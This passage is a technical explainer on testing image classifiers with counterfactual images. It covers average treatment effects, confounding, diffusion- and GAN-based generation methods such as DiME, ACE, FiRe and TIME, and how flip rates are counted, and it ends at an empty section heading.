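# Testing Explanations of Image Classifiers with Counterfactual Images and Average Treatment Effects

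## What is a counterfactual image, and what can it explain?

A counterfactual image is an altered version of a picture that shows how it would look if something in it were different, such as the same face with glasses or the same street without its cars. Researchers make these images to find out what an image classifier responds to. An image classifier is a program that has learned from labelled examples to sort pictures into classes, and the one researchers want to explain is called the target classifier. People cannot tell why it put a photograph in a certain class by reading its parameters, which often number in the many millions. Comparing its outputs for two versions of the photograph can explain at least part of the decision, because any difference in the output must come from a difference between the pictures.

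Take a classifier that labels photographs of faces "old" or "young", and suppose someone suspects that it relies on glasses.

### What the classifier outputs, and what its accuracy hides

From the pixels the classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, which can be any number. A fixed formula turns the logits into figures between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. With two classes it is

p(old) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

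where z is the logit for "old" minus the logit for "young". People usually call p(old) a probability, although nothing guarantees that 80 of every 100 faces with a score of 0.8 really belong to old people. A threshold then settles the decision. At the usual 0.5, a face with a score of 0.51 comes out "old" and a face with 0.49 comes out "young". When an edit carries a face across the threshold, so that the assigned class changes, the result is a flip.

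The size of an edit's effect depends on which output is measured. Suppose adding glasses raises the logit z by 1. For a face at the decision boundary, z = 0, the probability of "old" rises from 0.50 to 0.73. For a face at z = −3, it rises from 0.05 to 0.12 and the label stays "young". For a face at z = 3, it rises from 0.95 to 0.98 and the label stays "old". "The effect of glasses" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it refers to logits, probabilities or decisions.

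Accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly, reveals none of this. If 90% of the old people and 10% of the young people in a photo collection wear glasses, a classifier that responded only to glasses would label age correctly 90% of the time. Its accuracy would be the same on the training and test photographs, since both come from that collection. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, report that test data often contain the same accidental correlations as the training data, so accuracy stays high until the classifier is given images from elsewhere. Their examples from earlier work include a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture and one that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays from markers that differed between hospitals. The field calls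 this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums.

The suspicion about glasses has a real precedent. *Explaining in Style* (2021) introduced StylEx, an early system that searches for the visual attributes a classifier responds to. One of its test cases was a classifier of perceived age that was at least 95% accurate. When the researchers showed people animations of the top attribute StylEx had found for this classifier and asked what was changing, everyone used the word "glasses".

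### A flip or an average effect

Counterfactual images can help answer two questions about the age classifier. The first is which change to a single photograph would flip the classifier's decision. To show this, a counterfactual image must be close to the original but on the other side of the decision threshold. *Explaining in Style* also requires the difference between the two images to be easy to explain, which rules out two kinds of image. A photograph of an unrelated old person would be labeled "old", but it differs from the original in many ways at once. An adversarial example, which is an image altered slightly to push it into the wrong class, is close to the original, but people usually cannot interpret what changed.

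Another investigator may want to know how glasses affect the classifier's output across many photographs. This investigator picks the concept (any property of an image that a person can name) in advance, sets it in every picture and averages the change in output. This average effect may well be zero. If a face is still classified as "young" after glasses are added, it counts toward the average like any other, though it would be a failure for someone searching for a change that flips the label.

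The word "counterfactual" is used in two senses, which causes some confusion. In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) note that in research on explaining AI systems it means a similar sample with a different prediction, while in the theory of causation it means what would have happened under a hypothetical intervention, whether or not the prediction changes. They use "contrastive" for the first sense.

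Their own experiment uses an age classifier trained on CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. They took a man and a woman whom the classifier had labelled young and generated versions of each with glasses and with grey hair. Glasses changed neither label, while grey hair changed only the man's. They then repeated the edits on all the test photographs that the classifier labelled young and that lacked the concept being added. Grey hair changed the label in 31.8% of them and glasses in 0.2%. Two faces would have been a poor guide to the size of the grey-hair effect, which also differed by sex, at 58.0% for men and 18.1% for women.

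Glasses ranked first among the attributes for one age classifier and scored close to zero for another. These findings need not conflict, because the two studies used different classifiers, photographs and image-editing models, and reported different outputs. StylEx ranks attributes by the average change in a logit, while Bjøru and colleagues counted how often the predicted class flipped. Adding glasses could shift the logit towards "old" for every young face without changing any of the predicted classes.

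Either kind of result shows what changed in the picture, while the more familiar heat map shows only which regions mattered most to the output. Bjøru and colleagues ran Grad-CAM, a widely used heat-map method, on the same two faces. It marked the chin for the man and the area around the eyes for the woman. The marking around the eyes doesn't show whether the classifier responded to glasses, wrinkles or make-up. An edited image in which only the glasses differ shows whether the glasses themselves affect the output.

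This kind of explanation describes the classifier, not the world. If glasses raise p(old), it does not follow that people who wear glasses are more likely to be old, let alone that wearing glasses causes aging.

### Potential outcomes

Statisticians already had a vocabulary for comparing what happened with what would have happened, and work on classifiers borrows it. Let a patient i either undergo surgery or not. In the potential outcomes framework the patient has two outcomes, Yᵢ(1) with the surgery and Yᵢ(0) without it. The individual effect is Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0), and its mean over N patients is the average treatment effect, or ATE:

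ATE = (1/N) Σ [Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)].

We can observe only one of the two outcomes for each patient. *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* (Khademi and Honavar, 2020) gives the example of surgery, where doctors can see how a patient fares after the operation but not how the same patient would have fared without it. A randomised trial assigns the treatment at random, which makes the two groups comparable, so the difference between their mean outcomes estimates the ATE. The trial cannot determine the individual effects or, as *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (2026) notes, their full distribution, including the probability that the treatment harms rather than helps.

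A classifier is much easier to experiment on. If the treatment is glasses and the outcome is p(old), an investigator can run the classifier on a face without glasses and then on the same face with them, and the first run does not affect the second. The following scores are invented, and the threshold is 0.5.

| Face | Y(0), without glasses | Y(1), with glasses | Individual effect | Flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
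| A | 0.10 | 0.30 | +0.20 | no |
| B | 0.45 | 0.55 | +0.10 | yes |
| C | 0.70 | 0.85 | +0.15 | no |
| D | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.05 | no |
| Mean | 0.3875 | 0.4875 | +0.10 | 1 in 4 |

The ATE over these four faces is +0.10. Face A shows the largest individual effect, but its label does not flip. Face B's label flips with an effect half as large because its score started close to the threshold. If the operator lowers the threshold to 0.4, face B is classified as "old" with or without glasses and the only flip disappears, although the scores and the ATE stay the same. Face D's score moves in the opposite direction from the average. A drug trial could not show an individual effect like this, because each patient is observed either with the drug or without it.

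In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier to label faces as women or men, using photographs in which 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses. One test photograph with glasses scored 0.88 for "woman", and a generated version without them scored 0.40. The individual effect of the glasses is therefore 0.48, and with a threshold of 0.5, removing them changes the label from "woman" to "man". In another pair, for a classifier trained on data with a weaker imbalance (60% against 40%), removing the glasses only lowered the score from 0.94 to 0.92.

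All of this requires a second version of the picture. No method can recover a patient's missing outcome, but here the missing piece is an image, and the difficulty is in making it. For text, people can do this by hand. In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) started from 2,299 restaurant reviews and paid crowdworkers to rewrite them so that one aspect of the meal, such as the food or the noise, changed and everything else stayed the same. The result was 15,089 texts. Photographs are harder, because a photographer could take a sitter's portrait with and without glasses but could not make the sitter forty years older the same afternoon, and could do neither for a collection of strangers' portraits. So researchers usually use a generator, meaning any model that produces counterfactual images.

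The entry under Y(1) is then the classifier's response to a generated image, so its reliability depends on the quality of that image. Bjøru and colleagues acknowledge that their grey-haired images were of comparatively poor quality, and that this may have contributed to the flip in the man's label.

### Intervention and observation

Without a generator, one could compare a classifier's average scores on existing images, such as faces with and without glasses, but this can mislead when the feature being studied tends to occur with others. Goyal and colleagues illustrate the problem with a thought experiment. In a set of street photographs, the presence of cars and the presence of bicycles have a correlation of 0.8. A classifier trained on these photographs has nevertheless learned to recognise bicycles themselves, so its "bicycle" score hardly changes when someone edits the cars out of pictures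 that contain bicycles. Yet its average "bicycle" score is much higher for pictures with cars than for pictures without, because more of the pictures with cars contain bicycles. An investigator who only compares these averages will wrongly conclude that the classifier uses cars to detect bicycles.

This is confounding: a correlation between two concepts in the data makes one of them look influential when only the other is. The remedy is to set the concept oneself instead of selecting images that already have it. Causal theory writes the difference with the do-operator, introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The expression E[Y | C = 1] stands for the mean output over images that happen to contain concept C, and E[Y | do(C = 1)] for the mean output after someone has put C into the images, whatever they contained before. Subtracting the corresponding expressions for C = 0 gives an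 observed difference in one case and an ATE in the other. (For a concept and a classifier's output, Goyal and colleagues call this ATE the causal concept effect.)

For the age classifier, the observed difference can be large even when the ATE of glasses is zero. Suppose the classifier responds only to wrinkles, giving 0.9 to a wrinkled face and 0.1 to a smooth one, and that 70% of people with glasses have wrinkles, compared with 20% of those without. The mean score is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 for faces with glasses and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 for the others. The observed difference is 0.40, but the ATE is zero because adding or removing glasses doesn't change a face's score.

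Goyal and colleagues also showed this in practice, using drawings simple enough to control completely. Each image showed one bar, and the classifier had to identify whether it was horizontal or vertical. In the training data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. With enough training data, the classifier gave the same answer when the researchers changed only a bar's colour, so the effect of colour was zero. TCAV, an explanation method that uses correlations in the classifier's internal activations, still gave colour the maximum importance score of 1.0.

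A structural causal model sets out where the intervention enters. It is a list of equations, one for each quantity, that state how each arises from its causes, and for an image classifier it forms a chain:

concepts → image → classifier output.

The image is I = g(C₀, C₁, …, Cₖ, ε), where the Cs are the concepts present in the scene and ε covers everything else that shaped the picture, and the output is Y = f(I). Intervening with do(C₀ = 1) means replacing the equation that normally determines C₀ with C₀ = 1 and computing everything downstream as before. This removes confounding because whatever made cars appear alongside bicycles no longer affects whether there is a car. The machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that potential outcomes and structural models yield the same causal effects as long as both describe the same units.

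Anyone who changes one concept in an image must also decide whether the others should change with it. Goyal and colleagues assume that one can change a single concept and leave the others as they were, but admit that this may fail when concepts exclude one another. Bjøru and colleagues also model how concepts affect one another, so that making a person old raises the chance of grey hair and of glasses. These effects mattered for one young woman in their data. When they aged her face but gave her neither grey hair nor glasses, the classifier still classified her as young. With either one added, it classified her as old, even though glasses almost never changed the decision for a young face. The probability that ageing her would change the decision was 0.121 when age could affect grey hair and glasses, and zero when the model treated the concepts as independent.

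Investigators fully know only the last of the two arrows in the chain, the classifier f, which they can run on any image. They do not know g, the process that turns the contents of a scene into pixels. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) states the general rule that working out a counterfactual by replaying data through a system requires knowing every functional dependency on the causal paths from the point of intervention to the point of measurement. Editing chosen pixels meets this condition because the edit changes the image directly, and only f lies between the image and the classifier's output. Putting glasses on a face changes the scene, one arrow earlier, so a generator has to stand in for the unknown g.

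## How are counterfactual images made?

Researchers make counterfactual images differently depending on whether they want to flip a classifier's decision or measure an average effect. To flip the decision, they choose the target class and search for a change that makes the classifier predict it. To measure an average effect, they choose an edit, make it without using the classifier, and then run the classifier on the result. The search may turn up a feature that nobody had thought of, but it continues until an image flips the decision, so an edit made without the classifier is a fairer test of whether a particular concept matters.

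### The search objective

By the definition in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023), a search should find the smallest meaningful change that reaches the desired class. Most methods turn this into a single quantity to minimise over all candidate images x′:

L(x′, y′) + λ · d(x′, x).

Here x is the original image and y′ is the class the investigator wants to reach. The loss L, usually −log p(y′), is small when the classifier gives x′ a high probability of y′. The distance d grows as x′ departs from x, and the weight λ sets how much d counts. The following figures for a young face are invented.

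| Candidate image | p(old) | Loss | Distance | Total, λ = 0.1 | Total, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| The same face with grey hair | 0.60 | 0.51 | 4 | 0.91 | 2.51 |
| A photograph of an old stranger | 0.95 | 0.05 | 30 | 3.05 | 15.05 |

With λ = 0.1, the grey-haired version has the lowest total, and it changes the classifier's decision. With λ = 0.5, the original has the lowest total, so the search returns the picture unchanged.

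A computer can lower the total by following its gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel. But with an ordinary classifier, a search that can change every pixel freely tends to end in an adversarial example, as Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023) point out in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*. Practical methods therefore differ mostly in how they limit the images the search can reach.

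One early way to constrain the search was to let it only remove parts of the picture. In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) used a generative model to fill each gap with content that suited the surroundings, and looked for the smallest region whose replacement lowered the score of the predicted class. The results contained artefacts, and they suspected this was because the task was too easy. With 1,000 classes, a search can lower one score by raising any of the other 999, which is also how many adversarial examples work. They got cleaner results by looking for the smallest region that preserved the score when the generative model refilled everything else. Their method produces a heat map of important pixels rather than a counterfactual image.

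### Swapping regions with another image

Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, took the new content from a real photograph. Their method starts with a query image, which the classifier assigns to class c, and a "distractor" image, which it assigns to class c′. The method then looks for the smallest number of regions to copy from the distractor into the query to change the classifier's answer to c′.

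The copying takes place inside the classifier. The early layers of an image classifier turn a picture into a coarse grid of cells, each holding a list of numbers that describe one part of the picture, and the later layers compute the class from this grid. If h(I) is the grid for the query and h(I′) the grid for the distractor, the edited grid is

h(I*) = (1 − a) ∘ h(I) + a ∘ P h(I′).

The vector a contains a 1 for each cell to replace and a 0 for each cell to keep. The matrix P rearranges the distractor's cells, so that a beak in one corner can replace a beak in the middle. The symbol ∘ stands for cell-by-cell multiplication. The distance in this search is the number of 1s in a.

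Checking every combination of swaps would take far too long, so the method is greedy. It tries every pairing of one query cell with one distractor cell, keeps the swap that most increases the log-probability of c′, and repeats this until the class changes. A grid of 16 by 16 cells has 256 × 256 = 65,536 possible single swaps, and testing each one requires running the later layers. A faster version replaces the 0s and 1s with fractions and adjusts them by gradient descent. On bird photographs, it found the same solution as the exhaustive search over pairings in about 80% of cases.

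For a bird that the classifier labelled a crested auklet, the method picked out the beak and marked a red-faced cormorant's beak as the replacement. Goyal, Wu and colleagues call such explanations faithful by design because they come from the target classifier itself and not from a second trained model, which is an advantage over the methods that followed. But the method produces a grid of numbers that mixes two photographs, rather than an edited photograph, and there may be no picture from which the classifier's early layers would compute that grid.

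### Style coordinates and AttFind

StylEx, the system that found "glasses" for the age classifier, searches the settings of an image generator. The generator is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network is trained to produce images and a second is trained to tell them from real ones. StylEx uses StyleGAN2, a GAN in which a long list of numbers called style coordinates controls the image. Changing one coordinate often changes a single visible property.

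An ordinary GAN may fail to reproduce whatever the classifier relies on, so StylEx includes the classifier in the GAN's training. An encoder turns each training photograph into a compact code, and the generator rebuilds the photograph from that code and the classifier's output. Training penalises unrealistic images, poor reconstructions, and any difference between the classifier's outputs on the rebuilt and original images. The last penalty matters most where the evidence is subtle. For a classifier that detects a diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, a generator trained without the classifier produced only healthy retinas. Edits made with that generator flipped none of the classifier's decisions, but they flipped all of them when the classifier was included in training.

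A procedure called AttFind then looks for the coordinates that raise the score of a chosen class y.

1. It starts from a set of images that the classifier does not assign to y.
2. For each image, it shifts every style coordinate up and then down, and records how much the logit for y changes.
3. It averages these changes over the images and discards any coordinate for which both directions raise the logit.
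4. It keeps the coordinate and direction with the largest average.
5. It removes the images whose logit this coordinate raised by more than a set threshold, and repeats the procedure on the rest.

*Explaining in Style* notes in a footnote that the average in step 3 may be viewed as an estimate of the average causal effect. This interpretation fits the first coordinate best. Because of step 5, the second average covers only the images on which the first coordinate had little effect, so the ranking does not compare all the coordinates on the same images. The procedure returns only coordinate numbers, so a person has to look at edited images to decide what each coordinate stands for, such as glasses.

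To explain a single image, StylEx can change coordinates one at a time, always choosing the most influential one left, until the label flips. Changing up to ten coordinates flipped the label for 93.9% of 1,000 images in the perceived age task, but only 25.0% in the cat and dog task. Cats and dogs differ in many ways, and it took 40 coordinates to flip the label for 94% of those images. For one face in the age task, the coordinates with the largest effects differed from those with the largest average effects across the dataset.

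### Diffusion guidance

GANs have since given way to diffusion models, which *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) reports have outperformed them. A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Its forward process mixes an image x with random noise ε,

z_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · ε,

where α_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the step number t rises, so that the picture gradually disappears. A neural network learns the reverse. Given z_t, it predicts the mean μ and the variance Σ of the slightly less noisy z_(t−1). Starting from pure noise and repeating this step many times produces a new image. In guided diffusion each step also moves the mean from μ to μ − Σ∇L, where ∇L is the gradient of a loss, so the image moves towards a chosen class as it takes shape.

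The target classifier learned from clean photographs, so its output on a half-noised one is unreliable. According to *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026), methods differ mainly in how they deal with this. *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022) introduced the first method, DiME, which makes a clean image for the classifier at every step.

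1. Add noise to the photograph up to step 60 of 200, which preserves its overall layout.
2. From the current noisy image, run the ordinary denoising process all the way to a clean one.
3. On the clean image, compute the loss towards the target class plus a penalty for looking different from the original, and take the gradient.
4. Use this gradient to guide one denoising step of the noisy image, then return to step 2.

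If the finished image does not flip the decision, DiME starts again with a larger weight on the class loss, trying at most three weights. The inner runs in step 2 make DiME slow. The first takes about 60 denoising steps, the next 59, and so on down to 1. This adds up to 1,830 steps, close to the figure of around 1,800 per image in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*.

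DiME's success rate depends heavily on its settings. When Jeanneret and colleagues ran it on CelebA-HQ, a set of higher-resolution celebrity faces, it flipped 41% of the decisions with its default values and 97% after they increased the weight on the loss. A classifier that would respond to a stronger edit may therefore show a low flip rate because the search was too weak.

Two other methods avoid the inner runs. FastDiME, from *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023), estimates the clean image in one step. DVCE, from *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023), adds a second classifier that resists adversarial changes and so has cleaner gradients. It projects the second classifier's gradient onto a 30° cone around the target classifier's gradient, then follows the result. This makes the edits easier to interpret, but parts of them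 may reflect what the second classifier learned about old faces rather than what the target classifier responds to.

ACE, which Jeanneret and colleagues introduced a year after DiME, uses the diffusion model as a filter. It minimises

L(F(x′), y′) + λ · d(x′, x),

where F adds a little noise to the candidate image (5 steps out of 50 for CelebA) and then removes it. Denoising wipes out the fine patterns of an adversarial attack, so only changes that survive it can lower the loss. A standard attack algorithm can then do the searching.

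The filter also changes features it should leave alone, such as a person's hairstyle when the edit is meant to change the smile. ACE therefore has a second stage, which marks the areas where the edited image differs most from the original, regenerates those areas and restores the original everywhere else. *MaskDiME* (2026) introduced a method that restricts the edit during generation, using masks that it derives from the classifier's gradients and adjusts as the image forms.

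### What FiRe changes

In *FiRe*, Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026) abandoned the gradual descent through noise levels that DiME and MaskDiME share. They argue that an edit spreads across the whole picture at high noise levels, while at low levels the picture is too nearly fixed for a smile to appear. They also object to both ways of getting a clean image, because DiME's inner runs are slow and errors in one-step estimates like FastDiME's can make the gradients unstable.

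FiRe mixes the photograph with noise once, at 60% image and 40% noise, and keeps it at that noise level for up to 15 corrections. Each correction has four parts.

1. The gradient of the target class's logit shows which pixels the classifier is most sensitive to. FiRe takes the top few per cent (5% for smiles on CelebA and 12% for age) and keeps the largest connected patch as the region to edit.
2. FiRe changes the noisy image along the gradient of the loss, but only in this region and in regions from earlier corrections. Everything else returns to its starting state.
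3. A separately trained network, called Pixel Mean Flow, predicts a clean image from the noisy one in a single pass. FiRe pastes only the current region, with softened edges, into the original photograph.
4. If the classifier now gives the target class a probability of at least 0.85, the search stops.

The corrections also vary in size. After the first correction, the size is the base size multiplied by k/14 and by (0.85 − p)/0.85, where k is the number of corrections already made and p is the current probability of the target class. With k = 7 and p = 0.425, both factors are one half, so the correction is a quarter of the base size.

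Zeng and colleagues tested FiRe on smiles and age in two sets of celebrity faces, and on the removal of pacemakers from chest X-rays, where a classifier may use the device as a shortcut. FiRe flipped between 99.9% and 100% of the decisions on these five tasks. MaskDiME had already flipped at least 99.4%, which left little room for improvement. FiRe was about three times faster than MaskDiME and used an eighth of the computation, needing 6.37 minutes and 1.28 quadrillion arithmetic operations for 1,000 images. Its edits were also more precise. On the CelebA smile task, they changed an average of 1.71 facial attributes, compared with 2.78 for MaskDiME, as measured by a separate attribute-recognition network.

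These timings leave out training. FiRe needs its own generator for each dataset, which took between 8.5 and 20.4 hours to train on four processors, while several of the older methods can use existing diffusion models. If MaskDiME takes about 19 minutes per 1,000 images, FiRe is about 13 minutes faster, and would have to process nearly 100,000 CelebA images before the time saved equaled the 20.4 hours of training.

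An experiment on smiles in CelebA-HQ shows how much each part of the method contributes. The Pixel Mean Flow network with a single correction flipped 41.6% of decisions. Fifteen corrections along the usual descending noise levels flipped 90.3%, and fifteen at a fixed level flipped 95.2%. Adding FiRe's masks raised the rate to 99.9%. Stopping early did not change the flip rate, but it reduced the average number of changed attributes from 1.42 to 1.22.

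### Setting a named concept

An investigator who has chosen to test glasses needs a generator that can add them to an image. A conditional generator takes the value of a concept as an extra input, which it learns to use from labelled training images. Conditional variational autoencoders, an older kind of generator, also work this way. But setting the input to "glasses" and starting from random noise would produce an image of someone else wearing glasses, and the investigator needs one of the original person wearing them.

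The solution is inversion. It relies on a version of the denoising process called DDIM, which adds no fresh randomness along the way, so the same starting noise always gives the same image. The edit then has three stages:

1. Run the process backwards from the photograph, with the condition set to "no glasses", to find the noise that would have produced it.
2. Change the condition to "glasses".
3. Run the process forwards again from the same noise.

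The noise encodes the pose, the background and much of the person's identity, and the new condition adds the glasses. Ordinary DDIM inversion is approximate, so the face may come back slightly different even if the condition is unchanged. A refinement called EDICT keeps two copies of the noisy image and updates each using the other, so it can undo every step exactly.

The condition on its own often has too weak an effect, and most diffusion generators strengthen it with a technique that Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training they delete the condition at random from some of the examples. One network thereby learns to predict the noise in an image z both with the condition, ε(z, c), and without it, ε(z). At generation time they combine the two predictions:

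ε̃(z, c) = (1 + w) · ε(z, c) − w · ε(z).

This is the same as ε(z, c) + w · [ε(z, c) − ε(z)]. The bracketed term is the difference the condition makes, and the guidance scale w sets how many extra times to add it. If the network predicts a noise value of 0.5 for a pixel with "glasses" and 0.3 without, the result is 0.5 at w = 0 and 1.1 at w = 3.

By Bayes' rule, p(c | z) is proportional to p(z | c)/p(z), so with perfect predictions the bracket in the formula would give the direction in which the condition becomes more probable. The generator would then draw approximately from p(z | c) · p(c | z)^w, which favours images that clearly fit the condition. Raising w makes images clearer examples of the concept but less varied. Ho and Salimans caution that a trained network only approximates this, and that the bracket need not be the gradient of any classifier.

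Papers write the guidance scale either as w or as γ, which equals 1 + w. *Understanding Diffusion Models* (2022) uses γ. At γ = 0 the generator ignores the condition, at γ = 1 it follows the condition without strengthening it, and above 1 it also moves away from the unconditional prediction. A reported scale of 4 therefore means stronger guidance if it refers to w than if it refers to γ.

In a test of a classifier, the scale sets the strength of the treatment. Generated glasses may be faint at a low scale and exaggerated at a high one, so a measured effect of "glasses" is incomplete without the scale used.

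The word "classifier-free" refers to an earlier technique, classifier guidance, which steers a generator with the gradients of a separate classifier trained on noisy images. *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models* (2025) gives the burden of training that classifier as one reason to use classifier-free guidance instead. Ho and Salimans also worried that following a classifier's gradient resembles an adversarial attack on it. The same worry applies to DiME and its successors, whose gradients come from the classifier they are supposed to explain. Concept editing makes the image without using the target classifier, so although the classifier may still respond to a flaw in the edit, the edit wasn't tuned to produce that response.

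Text-guided editors use a written description, such as "a person with glasses", instead of a label. The investigator needs no labelled collection of faces, because the generator learned to link words and images from a huge set of captioned pictures. The edit may also change things other than the glasses, so some generators include a causal graph or confine the edit to one area. For simple objects, the investigator can also alter the pixels directly, without a generator.

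### Editing without gradients

Investigators can also use text-guided editing to search for changes that flip a classifier's prediction when the classifier is a black box, meaning that they can submit images and see its predictions but cannot inspect its gradients or parameters. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie do this in *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* with TIME, which builds on the text-to-image generator Stable Diffusion.

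TIME teaches the generator new "words" through textual inversion, a technique that leaves the generator unchanged and learns only the numerical code for each word. One word, learned from all the training images, captures the general look of the dataset. Another captures a class, and TIME learns it only from images that the target classifier assigns to that class. To turn a young face into an old one, TIME inverts the photograph with the word for "young" and regenerates it with the word for "old". It also adapts the guidance formula to

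(1 + w) · ε(z, new class) − w · ε(z, old class),

which moves the image away from the old class as well as towards the new one. In a test on 1,000 faces, this raised the share of flips from 75.9% to 92.9%.

Two settings control the strength of an edit in TIME, the guidance scale and the number of inversion steps. With 25 steps and a scale of 3, TIME flipped 30.1% of the decisions about smiles. With 35 steps and a scale of 5, it flipped 95.0%, but a measure of similarity to the original face fell from 0.90 to 0.63. If an edit fails, TIME repeats it with stronger settings. On the full CelebA-HQ test, it flipped 97.1% of the decisions about smiles and 89.9% of those about age, although a face-recognition network recognized only 79.3% of the age edits as the same person. On street scenes, where the classifier decides whether a car should stop or move forward, TIME flipped 81.8% of the decisions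 and altered most of the picture.

Jeanneret and colleagues report that making one image takes 45 seconds with TIME, 62 with ACE and 163 with DiME. TIME also needs only hours of training, because it uses Stable Diffusion, which is already trained.

However, counterfactual images made without gradients are harder to interpret. TIME's word for "old" captures whatever is common in the images that the classifier classifies as old. If many of those people wear glasses, the word may include glasses. TIME may then add glasses to a face even if they have no effect on the classifier's output, which flips because of the wrinkles added with them. This is the same confounding as in the example of cars and bicycles, but here it occurs within the edit. A gradient-based search has less of this problem because a feature with no effect on the output adds nothing to the gradient of the class loss, although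 the diffusion model may still add that feature to the image.

A newer system can make both kinds of edit with one generator. Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, start from a general-purpose image model such as CLIP, which turns an image into a vector z, and break z down into components. Some of these match properties that people can name. One mode of their system, DiDAE, reverses the sign of a chosen component and decodes the result into an image, without using the target classifier. The other mode first fits a linear approximation of the classifier, with weights w, and then moves z along component v until the approximate score changes sign:

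z′ = z − 2 · (wᵀz / wᵀv) · v.

Substituting this gives wᵀz′ = −wᵀz, so the approximation's prediction always flips, and the size of the step is more informative than the flip. If wᵀz is −2 and the component has a weight wᵀv of 0.5, the step is 8 units long, but with a weight of 0.05 it is 80. A component with little effect on the classifier can still produce a flip if the edit is extreme enough. Neither mode needs gradients at generation time. On simple synthetic images, DiDAE produced about 64 counterfactuals per second, compared with about 3 for FastDiME and 0.02 for DiME and ACE.

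### What each method needs

The last column of this table shows whether each method is suited to finding a flip or to measuring an average effect.

| Method | Gradients of the target classifier | Concept labels | Trained generator | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region swapping | Only in the fast version, but always access to internal layers | No | No | Flip |
| StylEx with AttFind | Yes, to train the generator | No, people name the attributes afterwards | GAN trained with the classifier | Flip, and the average effect of attributes it finds |
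| DiME | Yes | No | Diffusion model | Flip |
| ACE | Yes | No | Diffusion model | Flip |
| FiRe | Yes | No | Pixel Mean Flow model for each dataset | Flip |
| TIME | No | No, only the classifier's own predictions | Existing text-to-image model plus learned words | Flip |
| DiDAE, reversing a component | No | Optional | Diffusion decoder for an existing image model | Average effect |
| DiDAE, crossing the boundary | No, but a linear approximation of the classifier | Optional | The same decoder | Flip |
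| Conditional generation with inversion | No | Yes, to train the generator | Conditional diffusion model | Average effect |
| Text-guided editing | No | No, a written description | Existing text-to-image model | Average effect |

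## What does it show if the decision flips?

A search for a counterfactual image succeeds when the target classifier changes its answer, so researchers usually report how often that happened. The flip rate, also called validity, is the share of counterfactual images that receive the intended class:

flip rate = (1/N) Σ 1[f(x′ᵢ) = y′ᵢ].

Here f(x′ᵢ) is the class that the classifier assigns to the i-th counterfactual image, and y′ᵢ is the class the investigator wanted. 1[·] equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) defines N as the number of images on which an edit was attempted, including failed attempts.

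### What counts as a flip

Suppose a classifier sorts faces into "young", "middle-aged" and "old", and a search tries to turn six young faces into old ones. The sixth attempt fails to produce an image.

| Face | p(young) | p(middle-aged) | p(old) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
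| 6 | no image | no image | no image |

The flip rate of this search depends on the rule for counting:

| What counts as a flip | Flips | Out of | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any class except "young" is the most probable | 4 | 6 | 67% |
| "Old" is the most probable class | 3 | 6 | 50% |
| The same, leaving out the failed attempt | 3 | 5 | 60% |
| p(old) is at least 0.5 | 2 | 6 | 33% |
| p(old) is at least 0.85 | 1 | 6 | 17% |

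With only two classes, "any other class" and "the named class" are the same, but the decision threshold still matters, as it did when adding glasses raised a face's score from 0.45 to 0.55.

Published methods differ in the same ways. Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, only require the target class to be the most probable. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, continue until the score reaches 0.75, or 0.25 if it started above 0.5, while FiRe stops at 0.85. Stricter requirements need stronger edits, which may look less realistic. A loop like Goldwasser and Hooker's flips 100% of the images it finishes, so its flip rate is informative only if N also includes the images it did not finish.

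A high flip rate also doesn't guarantee that the classifier is confident in the new label. On the age task in CelebA-HQ, *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) reports flip rates of 94.55% for DiME and 63.45% for ACE, but it also reports that the classifier had little confidence in the labels DiME produced.

The flip rate depends on the classification task as well as the method. In the 2025 benchmark by Bender and colleagues, ACE flipped 99.0% of decisions about smiles, 51.0% of those about blond hair and 3.4% of those on Square, a set of synthetic images of a square on a plain background.

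### The argument that a flip is faithful by construction

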